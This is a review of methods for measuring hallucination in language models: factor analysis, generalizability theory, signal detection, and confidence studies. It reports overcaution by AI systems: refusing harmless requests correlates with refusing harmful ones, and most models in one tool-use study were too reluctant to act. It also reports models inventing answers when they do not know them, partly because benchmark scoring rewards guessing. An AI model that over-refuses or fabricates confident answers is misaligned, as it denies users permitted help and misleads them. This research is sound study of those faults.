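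The result seems to conflict with the finding by Desai and colleagues that a second trait hardly improved predictions when they paired knowledge benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, with one another. Both can be right, because a factor analysis of thousands of models can detect a dimension that is too weak to matter much for predicting individual answers from 53 models. Huang and Gu's method may also make the factors look more separate than they are, because it requires them to be uncorrelated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate and estimated by how much.

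The estimates for individual models were imprecise even with this much data. Huang and Gu calculated a range of ranks that should contain each model's true rank. For the five highest-scoring models on each factor, every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of ranks. Simulations suggest that these ranges are somewhat wider than necessary, but readers still could not use the third factor to pick the model that best resists misconceptions.

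The two studies make it plausible that models differ consistently in how readily they repeat popular errors, which is one kind of hallucination. They provide much less evidence about the kind that AA-Omniscience measures. Both scored answers as pass or fail, with no separate category for abstention, and the leaderboard that supplied the Metabench data used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in which models could not decline to answer. Neither study could therefore have identified a separate factor for models' tendency to make up an answer when they don't know it.

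### How much of a score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory deals with a different problem from factor analysis. Researchers use it to divide the variation in scores among its sources, and then to work out how far an average over a given number of items can be trusted. When every model answers every item once, the score of model m on item i is

score = overall average + effect of m + effect of i + remainder.

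The effect of m is how far model m tends to be above or below average across items, and the effect of i is the same measure for item i across models. The remainder combines random noise with the interaction, which is how much better or worse a model does on a particular item than those two effects would lead us to expect. Separating the noise from the interaction requires more than one answer from each model to each item.

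Write V(m), V(i) and V(r) for the variances of the model effect, the item effect and the remainder, and n for the number of items. There are then two reliabilities, each between 0 and 1:

- Reliability for ranking: G = V(m) / (V(m) + V(r)/n)
- Reliability for absolute level: Φ = V(m) / (V(m) + V(i)/n + V(r)/n)

The formula for G omits item difficulty because hard items lower every model's score without changing the ranking. The formula for Φ includes it because a different set of items could raise or lower all the scores together. A claim that one model hallucinates less than another therefore depends on G, while a claim that a model hallucinates 20% of the time depends on Φ.

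In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues applied this method to Whiteboard, a benchmark that scores each response for both imagination and hallucination. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks. One task was to write a story using only the facts on a sheet, including that a character called Otto can identify coins by their weight. A response counted as hallucinated if the weight also revealed which spice stall the coins came from, because nothing on the sheet supported that. Software scored the responses by fixed rules, without a language model as judge.

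For imagination, items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in the study's scores and models for only 0.41%, with a reliability of 0.567 for ranking and 0.248 for absolute level. An appendix on the limits of the benchmark repeats these figures without naming the axis, but the detailed reliability analysis assigns 0.567 and 0.248 to imagination, and putting the variance shares into the formulas above gives both numbers. The reliabilities for hallucination were considerably better, at 0.765 for ranking and 0.663 for absolute level. Working backwards from those two values gives the approximate variance shares for hallucination.

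| | Imagination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to models | 0.41% | about 2.4% |
| Variance due to items | 74.5% | about 39% |
| Interaction and noise | about 25% | about 59% |
| Reliability for ranking (G) | 0.567 | 0.765 |
| Reliability for absolute level (Φ) | 0.248 | 0.663 |

The model accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in whether a single response contains a hallucination, and the task accounts for about sixteen times as much. This small share doesn't show that models hardly differ, because averaging over 80 tasks largely removes the interaction and noise but keeps the model's own effect, giving a reliability of 0.765. By the same formula, about 220 tasks would raise it to 0.9.

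For comparison, *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) pooled 889 sets of answers to psychological tests and found an average reliability between 0.794 and 0.868, depending on the estimation method. Whiteboard's ranking of models by hallucination is a little less reliable than a typical psychological test. Its absolute scores are even less reliable, so a hallucination score from these 80 tasks should not be compared with a score from another 80.

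There are two reasons not to read the 0.765 as the reliability of a general tendency to hallucinate. First, it applies only to new tasks that resemble the old ones, so it does not cover recalling facts or summarising contracts. Second, Tang and colleagues count more things as hallucination than most people would. In one coding task, a model wrote some reasoning before the required structured output, and the software recorded this format error under one of the ten hallucination subtypes. Part of the stable difference between models could therefore be a difference in how well they follow format instructions. Still, across the 79 models, the scores correlated at 0.67 with the average ratings of two people who judged the same responses for unsupported content.

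The size of the model effect depends on which models are tested as well as on the tasks. Tang and colleagues switched off reasoning for all 79 models and calculated the reliabilities from the 58 that produced a scorable response to every task. A panel with both very cautious and very reckless models would have a larger V(m), and therefore a higher reliability, on the same 80 tasks.

### Reliable scores without the intended trait

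High reliability can be misleading because it shows that something about the models is consistent, but not what it is. Meyer and colleagues, whose personality study attributed most differences between models to a preference for one end of the rating scale, also gave their 56 models 24 questionnaires and tasks about taking risks. On instruments whose items nearly all pointed in one direction, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96. A psychologist would normally take that as good evidence of a trait. On instruments with equal numbers of items pointing in each direction, reliability fell to about zero.

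Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the consistency of the answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The models' apparent reliability therefore depended almost entirely on how the items were worded. Tasks were no better than questionnaires in this respect. In a choice between two lotteries, a model that prefers option B appears risk-seeking if B is always the risky one.

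The reasoning behind these results is simple enough to apply elsewhere. Suppose each answer depends on a trait, which pushes opposite items in opposite directions, and on a bias, which pushes them all the same way. If ρ is the correlation across models between raw answers to the two kinds of item, the share of the differences between models that comes from the bias is

(1 + ρ) / 2.

The neuroticism correlations of +0.68 among models and −0.82 among people give shares of 84% and 9%.

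The safety benchmarks also reward opposite behaviors, with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench giving credit for refusing harmful requests and OR-Bench-Hard for answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlate at −0.67 to −0.77, so refusing harmful requests correlates with refusing harmless ones at about +0.67 to +0.77. The formula then gives a bias share of 84% to 89%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that trait and bias matter equally on both kinds of test, but it suggests that models differ mainly in how readily they refuse any request, and much less in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

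This example also shows where the analogy with personality tests ends. Agreeing with every statement on a questionnaire is a nuisance because it hides the trait the psychologist wants to measure. But users notice and care when a model refuses every other request, and a lawyer who receives an invented citation is affected by the model's readiness to answer without knowing. That readiness is half of what a hallucination test should measure, rather than an artifact, so the personality results give no reason to think that differences in hallucination are unreal.

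These results give a reason to distrust reliability as evidence of whether hallucination is a stable trait. If a test contains only questions that no model can answer, declining is the right response to every item. Such a test would probably be very reliable, but it could not distinguish a model that declines only when it doesn't know the answer from one that declines everything. On a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, scores on the items may correlate weakly even if each model's habit of answering never changes, so low reliability would not prove that hallucination is random.

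Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias was fairly stable, but more stable within one type of instrument than between questionnaires and tasks. If hallucination is similar, a model could have one stable tendency to hallucinate when answering short factual questions and a different, equally stable one when writing long reports.

### How many models an estimate needs

Thousands of people may answer fifty questions in a human exam, whereas benchmarks have thousands of questions and often fewer than a hundred models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRT methods work under these conditions, using simulations based on six widely used benchmarks. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true traits and item properties, generates answers from them, and checks whether an estimation method recovers those values.

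The team ran 18,000 simulated conditions with three IRT models and four estimation methods. The two classical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The other two, variational inference and a neural network of the kind introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, were faster and handled large benchmarks better. However, their rankings of models and estimates of item properties could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

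Abilities are likely to be unevenly distributed in practice, because language models tend to form clusters, such as a group of leading systems and a larger group of small open ones. For hallucination, there could be a further split between models that were trained to abstain and models that were not. Many estimation methods assume that abilities follow a bell curve and pull uncertain estimates towards its middle. When there is little data to correct this assumption, it can make two groups look closer together than they are.

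Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how stable item estimates were in their own data by splitting their models at random into two halves and estimating every item's discrimination in each. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept, on average, only 28% of it in the second, and the figure for HarmBench was 38%, so most of the apparent discrimination was due to chance. The figures rose to 68% and 76% after the team added assumptions that rule out extreme values. A researcher who used the uncorrected estimates to pick the "best" hallucination questions would mostly pick questions that happened to suit one set of models.

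Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the precision of item estimates depends mainly on the respondents, which here are the models. Adding questions makes each model's score more precise but does little to establish how difficult or discriminating any one question is. It also does little to establish how many traits there are, because a correlation between two traits across 50 models has only 50 data points, however long the tests are. Testing the same model again reduces the noise in its score but does not add an independent respondent.

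Testers can learn more from the same respondents when they can see the probability each model assigned to every option of a multiple-choice question. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both pass, but the probabilities distinguish them. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding respondents with such probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding respondents with pass-or-fail marks. However, these probabilities are not available for many commercial models, and there is no simple probability to record for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

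### Fifty relatives are not fifty respondents

Counting models overstates the evidence when many of them are related. Two versions of Qwen may share training data, training methods and most of their parameters, so they are likely to answer the same questions correctly and make the same mistakes. Testing the second version therefore adds less evidence than testing a model from an unrelated developer. The usual margins of error don't account for this because they assume that every model is an independent draw. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related models can violate this assumption in their method too.

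Survey researchers have a formula for the same problem, which arises when they interview several people from each household. If n respondents come in groups of k, and the correlation within a group is r, the survey is worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent respondents when it comes to estimating an average. Fifty models from five families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, are worth about nine. If all fifty came from one family, they would be worth about two.

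The loss matters a great deal for the correlations that decide whether a trait exists. Suppose that two hallucination tests correlate at 0.5. With 50 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, which rules out zero. With nine, it runs from about −0.25 to 0.87, which rules out almost nothing. (The survey formula is only a rough guide for correlations, but the direction of the effect is the same.)

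Related models can also produce a factor that is not a trait. If one developer trained all its models on corrections of popular myths, they would all do well on TruthfulQA, and a factor analysis would find a dimension on which that developer's models score highly. That dimension would reflect one company's training decision, so it would not show that truthfulness is a trait of models in general.

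All of the large studies have this problem. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen series and another 52 from Mistral, OpenAI and Google. Two of the 192 appeared to be the same model under different names. The 5,055 models in the Metabench data come from a public leaderboard to which anyone could submit a model, and many were modified versions of the same few originals. The misconception factor must therefore rest on far fewer than 5,055 independent models, though nobody has estimated how many.

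Tang and colleagues checked how much their results depended on individual developers by removing each of the 18 in turn. Without corrections for overlap between the two axes, six links between a type of imagination and a type of hallucination had passed all the statistical tests, but removing one developer could leave as few as one of the six. The corrected versions kept at least 70% of their links whichever developer was removed. Other researchers could run the same check on a truthfulness factor or a hallucination ranking without testing new models.

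## Separating what a model knows from its readiness to answer

Signal detection theory makes use of abstentions, which the factor analyses of TruthfulQA had no category for. Psychologists have long applied the theory to listeners deciding whether they heard a faint tone. Some listeners hear better than others, and some say "yes" on weaker evidence. The theory measures these two differences separately.

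### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

For factual questions, having the right answer takes the place of the tone, and answering instead of abstaining takes the place of saying "yes". A model scores a hit when it has the right answer and gives it. It produces a false alarm when it lacks the right answer and answers anyway, which is a hallucination if it signals no doubt. The hit rate H is the share of questions the model answers among those it could get right. The false alarm rate FA is the share it answers among those it could not. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, are then

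d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A model that answers equally often whether or not it has the right answer has a sensitivity of 0. A positive criterion means the model leans towards abstaining, and a negative one means it leans towards answering.

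Suppose three models face 200 questions, and each could get the same 100 right.

| Model | Answers when it has the right answer | Answers when it lacks it | d′ | c | Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience denominator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1 | −0.5 | 50/116 = 43% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 1 | +0.5 | 16/150 = 11% |
| C | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2 | 0 | 16/116 = 14% |

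Models A and B are equally good at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. B has a higher confidence threshold for answering, so it gives 34 fewer wrong answers than A and also 34 fewer right ones. C is better at making this distinction, so it gives as many right answers as A and as few wrong ones as B. B still has a lower hallucination rate than C, because each right answer B withholds adds to the rate's denominator. A leaderboard that uses this rate can therefore rank a model higher for answering less often, even if another model is better at distinguishing which questions it can answer.

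Sensitivity matters most to users who can tolerate very few errors. If A were strict enough to answer only 4% of the questions it could not get right, it would also answer only 23% of the questions it could get right. Under the same limit, C would still answer 60% of the questions it could get right.

All three models know the same amount, so sensitivity is separate from knowledge. A higher criterion corresponds to a lower answering tendency in the two-step tree, but the tree has no counterpart to sensitivity.

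The hit rate is hard to measure because when a model abstains, the tester can't see what it would have said. A tester can address this by asking every question twice, once with permission to decline and once without, or by including some questions that have no answer. A leaderboard can't provide either number if models are asked each question only once, with permission to decline.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

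The overclaiming questionnaire, a psychological test that Delroy Paulhus and colleagues described in 2003, asks people how familiar they are with names, events and ideas, some of which are invented. Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know an invented one is a false alarm. The same answers therefore give separate scores for knowledge and for readiness to claim it.

A version for language models would need obscure real items as well as invented ones. Fan and colleagues found that models guess more readily about obscure real paintings and papers than about invented ones, so a test with only invented items could make a model look more cautious than it is.

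*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to hallucination. A model may hallucinate because it has low sensitivity, meaning that it discriminates poorly between questions it can and cannot answer, or because its criterion for answering is too lax. The paper adds that a model can also err by abstaining when it has enough evidence to answer. It counts a lack of knowledge as a failure of sensitivity, but the two are worth distinguishing, because a small model that knows few answers and gives only those has excellent sensitivity. The paper proposes a programme of measurement, so evidence that sensitivity and criterion can vary separately has to come from other studies.

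### Equal knowledge, unequal hallucination

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on factual questions about people, places and things drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Software separated out the abstentions, then compared each remaining response with the subject's Wikipedia description and labelled it "aligned" if the two were similar enough and hallucinated if not.

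Two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, both gave aligned responses to 38.80% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.20% and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%. Excluding abstentions, the hallucination rates are 43.64% for Llama and 60.21% for Gemma. When the software then checked individual facts in the aligned responses, both models had error rates of about 52%.

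Robertson and colleagues did not make models answer the questions they had declined, so their data can't show whether Llama could have described some of those subjects. If it could, it knows more than Gemma and withholds part of its knowledge. If it couldn't, the models know about the same amount and differ in their criteria for answering. Either way, Gemma's high rate is largely due to its almost never abstaining.

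A model can abstain often and still hallucinate often when it answers. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B abstained on 56% of questions and still hallucinated in half of its remaining responses. GPT-5 mini abstained on 50% and hallucinated in only 8% of the rest, though it probably also knows more. Claude Opus 4.1 abstained on 37% of questions and GPT-4.1 on almost none, yet both hallucinated in 10% to 11% of the responses they gave. If Opus had abstained mainly on subjects it could not describe, its remaining responses should have been more accurate than GPT-4.1's, unless it knew much less.

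The software's labels agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, and a true response could fail the comparison with Wikipedia because it emphasised different things. Random labelling errors could not produce a 29-point gap between Llama and Gemma, but differences in the models' styles might explain some of it.

### Fitting the whole curve

A single pair of hit and false alarm rates describes a model at one threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, traced the whole curve across thresholds for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions. The models could not abstain, so Cacioli used the average probability that a model gave to the words of its answer as the evidence and calculated both rates at a series of cut-offs.

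Two of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B, one before and one after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On trivia questions, their sensitivities were almost equal, at 1.45 before tuning and 1.39 after. The criterion moved from −1.92 to −2.40, towards greater confidence. We would expect this pattern if tuning changed the model's readiness to answer without changing how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. But this is only one comparison, and a criterion that describes probabilities may not match what a model does when it can decline to answer.

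Knowledge and sensitivity also moved in opposite directions when Cacioli raised the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the untuned Llama's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, while the area under its curve, a measure of sensitivity, rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Cacioli attributes the rise in sensitivity to the higher temperature spreading out the probabilities, so that those of right and wrong answers overlapped less.

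The fits also showed that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. The simple formula for d′ assumes that the two vary equally, so its result can change when only the model's criterion does. Suppose a model's rates follow z(H) = 1 + 0.6 × z(FA). At a false alarm rate of 50%, the formula gives a d′ of 1.0. If the model becomes stricter and the false alarm rate falls to 16%, d′ rises to 1.4, although the model is no better at judging its answers. The formula is therefore safest for comparing models with similar criteria.

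Cacioli's data suggest why sensitivity is hard to improve. In most conditions, the models gave the reference wording of the right answer no higher a probability than their own wrong answers, so sensitivity was about 0. When Cacioli used randomly chosen wrong answers instead, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. A model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it rates as most probable, so they are the hardest for it to distinguish from right ones. The exact values are less trustworthy than the comparisons, because a human check found that the automatic marking had missed about 30% of the right answers.

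### Deciding whether to act

The two broadest signal detection studies of language models concern actions, not factual answers. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which can use tools to send emails, delete files or transfer money. Each of the 263 tasks has two versions that differ in one detail, and the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. In one task, the agent must write a briefing from an approved policy document. In the version where it should abstain, the file lists 2024 as the approved version, but the official registry lists 2025. Here a hit is an abstention when the agent should abstain, so a positive criterion means the model leans towards acting.

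Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models had almost equal criteria, 0.54 and 0.56, so the weakness in the formula cannot explain the difference in their sensitivity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar sensitivities, 1.78 and 1.73, but their criteria were 0.47 and 0.01. Two models can therefore be about equally good at recognising when to stop but differ considerably in how readily they go ahead.

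Liu and colleagues also grouped the models by provider and concluded that the criterion was the clearest mark of where a model came from.

| Group | Models | Mean criterion (range) | Mean sensitivity (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.29) | 1.61 (1.46 to 1.73) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.54) | 1.32 (0.99 to 1.78) |
| Google | 2 | 0.70 (0.56 to 0.85) | 1.77 (1.49 to 2.06) |
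| Open-weight models | 6 | 0.51 (0.35 to 0.76) | 1.32 (1.27 to 1.44) |

The clustering is real but loose, as OpenAI's range covers nearly all of Anthropic's and overlaps with that of the open-weight group, which combines models from several developers. In the published values for each model, the four groups account for about 55% of the variance in the criterion and about 45% of the variance in sensitivity, compared with about 19% expected by chance. Criteria also changed between versions. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, the criterion moved towards acting, from 0.49 to 0.76, while sensitivity barely changed. A buyer therefore cannot safely assume that a developer's next model will be equally cautious.

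A model that is cautious about acting may not be cautious about answering. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5 was more restrained than Claude Haiku 4.5, with a criterion of 0.04 against 0.29. Yet GPT-5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was about three times Haiku's. This compares only two models, the settings may have differed, and a hallucination rate is not a criterion. Still, if models had a general readiness to go ahead on weak evidence, both tests should have ranked these two in the same order.

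### A reliable criterion that does not travel

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested this kind of generality directly. Their diagnostic, FlipAct, asks 44 open models whether using a tool would be wise in a physical situation. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. The models only answer yes or no and never use the tools. A fixed rule calculates how much closer the tool would bring the room to its normal state, which gives an evidence score E between −3 and +3. The right answer is yes if the score is above 0. The team fitted each model's answers with

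P(yes) = σ(a(E − τ)),

which has the same form as the two-parameter model in item response theory. The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ (tau) is the score at which the model says yes half the time, so a positive value means that it is too reluctant to act.

Sensitivity behaved like an ability. It generally rose with size within a model family, and models with high sensitivity on FlipAct also tended to show high sensitivity on three of four external tests of when to act. The criterion did not depend on size in the same way. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion the team could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to act.

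Some of that reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four of the models, this preference explained almost all of the apparent caution. The other twelve were still reluctant after the team removed it.

Both measures were highly consistent within FlipAct, with split-half reliability above 0.9. But a model's criterion on FlipAct did not consistently predict its criterion on four other tests. Across 18 models, the correlation was −0.01 with a test of when to call a tool, near zero with two others, and 0.51 with the fourth, though that last figure depended on three models. This is strong evidence against a single readiness to act that ranks models in the same order on every test.

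The team then changed the criterion within individual models. Adding a direction to a model's internal activity made it readier to act. The researchers trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model, which moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. They tested this with four models on six outside benchmarks, and the criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. On the yes-or-no benchmarks, training a model to favour the word "yes" worked as well or better. On the two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the imitation training moved the criterion further than the "yes" training did in both models tested.

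These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations. Something inside each model seems to influence its readiness to answer on many tasks, but the differences between tasks are large enough to change how the models rank. A developer could therefore make a model more cautious across tasks, even if we couldn't tell from any single test which developer's model is the most cautious.

### Whether confidence causes abstention

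Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models the same 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions twice, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. They measured each model's confidence in the first round, before it could abstain, using the probability of the option it chose.

Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second for all four models. For GPT-4o, confidence was a much better predictor than question difficulty, which the team measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs. The models' verbal reports of how sure they were also helped to predict abstention, although they were a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

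GPT-4o's results also allow a rough estimate of its sensitivity. When it had to choose an answer, it got 637 of 1,000 questions right. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and declined 566. Assuming its choices stayed the same, it answered about 47% of the questions it could get right and 37% of those it could not, which gives a d′ of about 0.26. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 637 were lucky guesses and its preferred option changed on about 18% of questions. Even so, declining more than half the questions raised the accuracy of its answers only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

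GPT-4o did not make full use of the evidence in its answer probabilities. On a separate set of questions, the probability of its chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.8. The instructions may be part of the reason, since they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

To test whether confidence affects a model's readiness to answer, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They found the direction in that activity that distinguished high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, then shifted the activity either way along it while asking the model 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. The accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. As a share of all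 questions, wrong answers therefore rose from about 14% to 43% and right answers from about 20% to 50%, although the intervention did not change what the model knew.

The experiment shows that an internal direction controls abstention, but it shows less clearly that this direction represents confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain, so the direction could include an inclination to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. Their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence has the same problem, because its measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining. The first-round results support the causal claim better on this point, because that round had no option to abstain.

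Models differ widely in how readily they answer, even on identical questions. The four models abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, and the team left it out of the analysis.

### Confidence that models share

A model could act on its confidence and still be a poor judge of its own knowledge. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. They wanted to know whether a model's confidence reflects its own particular abilities, beyond how hard the questions are for language models in general.

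The researchers assumed that each model has a hidden, continuous level of confidence and says yes when that confidence passes the model's own threshold. They could then estimate how strongly the hidden levels correlate between models, even if one model says yes far more often than another. On general knowledge questions from the benchmark SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variance. The models largely agreed on which questions looked hard and differed mainly in their thresholds. Questions on law and on a wider range of subjects also had a leading factor, but it was less dominant. On mathematics and programming, the answers violated the assumptions of the method, so the researchers treated those results as exploratory.

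Moran and Whiting then looked at questions where one model expressed confidence and another did not. If confidence reflected each model's own strengths, the confident model should have done better. On SQuAD, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's own confidence, averaged over 20 attempts, predicted its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average confidence of all the models.

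Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the responses showed that reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. That definition is too strict for hallucination, because a model that tries to recall a date, finds no convincing answer and declines has still avoided a hallucination. Their result is therefore strong evidence that models judge their own abilities poorly in advance, but weaker evidence about what models can detect while answering.

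The evidence that confidence drives abstention is also compatible with models sharing a signal of how hard a question is. A model may decline because a question looks hard, even if it knows the answer and the question looks equally hard to other models. Sensitivity would then depend largely on the shared signal, while the threshold would differ more between models.

Moran and Whiting offer some evidence that thresholds are steady. Models that said yes more often than others in one set of confidence questions tended to do so in the others, with a moderate typical correlation of about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. But there were only five sets, three about mathematics problems and two about SQuAD, so four of the ten correlations are between versions of the same benchmark. Two benchmarks are too few to show that a model's level of confidence is stable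 in general.

### How training could set the threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models might learn to answer too readily. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will score higher, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks will favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests cannot offset this pressure and that the main benchmarks must change their scoring.

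The penalty for an error determines the best threshold. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the guess with a 30% chance of success loses 0.4 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, the chance has to be above 75%. Two developers who penalized errors differently in training could produce models with the same knowledge and very different hallucination rates.

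The argument is theoretical, but the other studies make it plausible. Dong and colleagues showed that training can move the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Liu and colleagues would also expect training that rewards action to produce a shift like the one between DeepSeek's two versions. Neither result shows how much of the difference between today's models comes from how benchmarks are scored.

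Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to pretraining as well as grading. During pretraining, a model learns from a large collection of text, and they argue that its errors depend on how rare a fact is. For example, a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. They compare generating true statements with the easier task of classifying statements as true or false, using a test with equal numbers of each. Roughly, the rate at which a model generates false statements must be at least twice its error rate on that test.

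Suppose a model cannot tell the true birthday from the false ones for 20% of people. If it rejects every date for those people, it misclassifies a fifth of the true statements. If it accepts every date, it misclassifies a fifth of the false ones. True and false statements each make up half the test, so its error rate is 10% either way. Doubling this gives a hallucination rate of at least about 20%. This bound is approximate, and it assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that false statements far outnumber true ones. The second assumption holds for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

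Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many facts a model has failed to learn. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the team expects a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can bring the hallucination rate below that share by teaching the model to abstain, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements. This training does not always succeed. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

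In the two-step tree, rare facts are hard items, so a model whose criterion never changes will give more wrong answers on a test about obscure people than on one about famous people. The size of the difference depends on how readily the model answers.

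## What happens when the same model is asked differently

Artificial Analysis ranks models on a single run of AA-Omniscience. To check that one run was enough, Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and each model's net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure is probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes it less than half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. On the published scale, changing a single answer from right to unanswered moves the score by about 0.017, so a standard deviation below 0.005 would be implausibly small.

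Such a score is precise, meaning that repeated runs give nearly the same result, but many individual answers can change between runs. If a model were equally likely to answer right or wrong on 900 of the 6,000 questions, its net score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.005. Because all ten runs used the same prompt, they can't show whether the score would hold under a different one.

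### What lasts and what depends on the situation

Psychologists face the same problem with people. Someone may score high on an anxiety questionnaire because they are an anxious person or because they have an exam in ten minutes. Latent state-trait theory separates the two. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015), in *A theory of states and traits--revised*, start from the fact that observations are fallible and never take place outside a situation. The theory divides a score into three parts:

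score = trait + state residual + error

The trait is what lasts across situations. The state residual is what the particular situation adds or takes away for that person, and the error is what would change even if the situation stayed the same. *Developing evaluating and interpreting personality state measures* describes consistency as the share of the variance in scores that comes from the trait, and specificity as the share that comes from the state residual. Their sum is the reliability.

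Suppose that on some hallucination test, 60% of the variance between models comes from the trait, 35% from differences in how the prompt affects each model, and 5% from error. Scores from two runs with the same prompt would correlate at 0.95, but scores from two runs with unrelated prompts would correlate at only 0.60. A tester who only repeated the first prompt could not detect the prompt's effect. Averaging each model's score over ten prompts would raise the trait's share of the variance to about 94%.

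Steyer and colleagues also point out that everyone has a past. People remember the first test when they take the second, so a psychologist can never repeat a situation exactly. A language model that starts a new conversation usually has no memory of the last one, so a tester can repeat the situation as often as necessary. This makes error easy to measure, but it also means that ten identical runs provide little information about anything else.

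Large effects of the situation would not rule out a trait, since people differ in their average behaviour even though each person's behaviour varies a lot from one moment to the next. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), which applies this theory to language models, cites a study of Reddit users in which 72–74% of the variance in trait-related behaviour was within persons (measurement noise included).

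### Equal and unequal reactions

A new prompt can raise or lower every model's hallucination rate without changing the models' order on a leaderboard. The order can change if the prompt affects some models more than others, as these invented rates illustrate.

| Model | Plain prompt | Cautious prompt, equal reactions | Cautious prompt, unequal reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
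| B | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 35% |

If the cautious prompt lowers every rate by 20 points, C still has the lowest rate and A the highest. If B's rate falls much more than the others, it drops below C's. The average rate falls by 15 to 20 points in both cases, so a study that reports only the average could not show whether the ranking changed.

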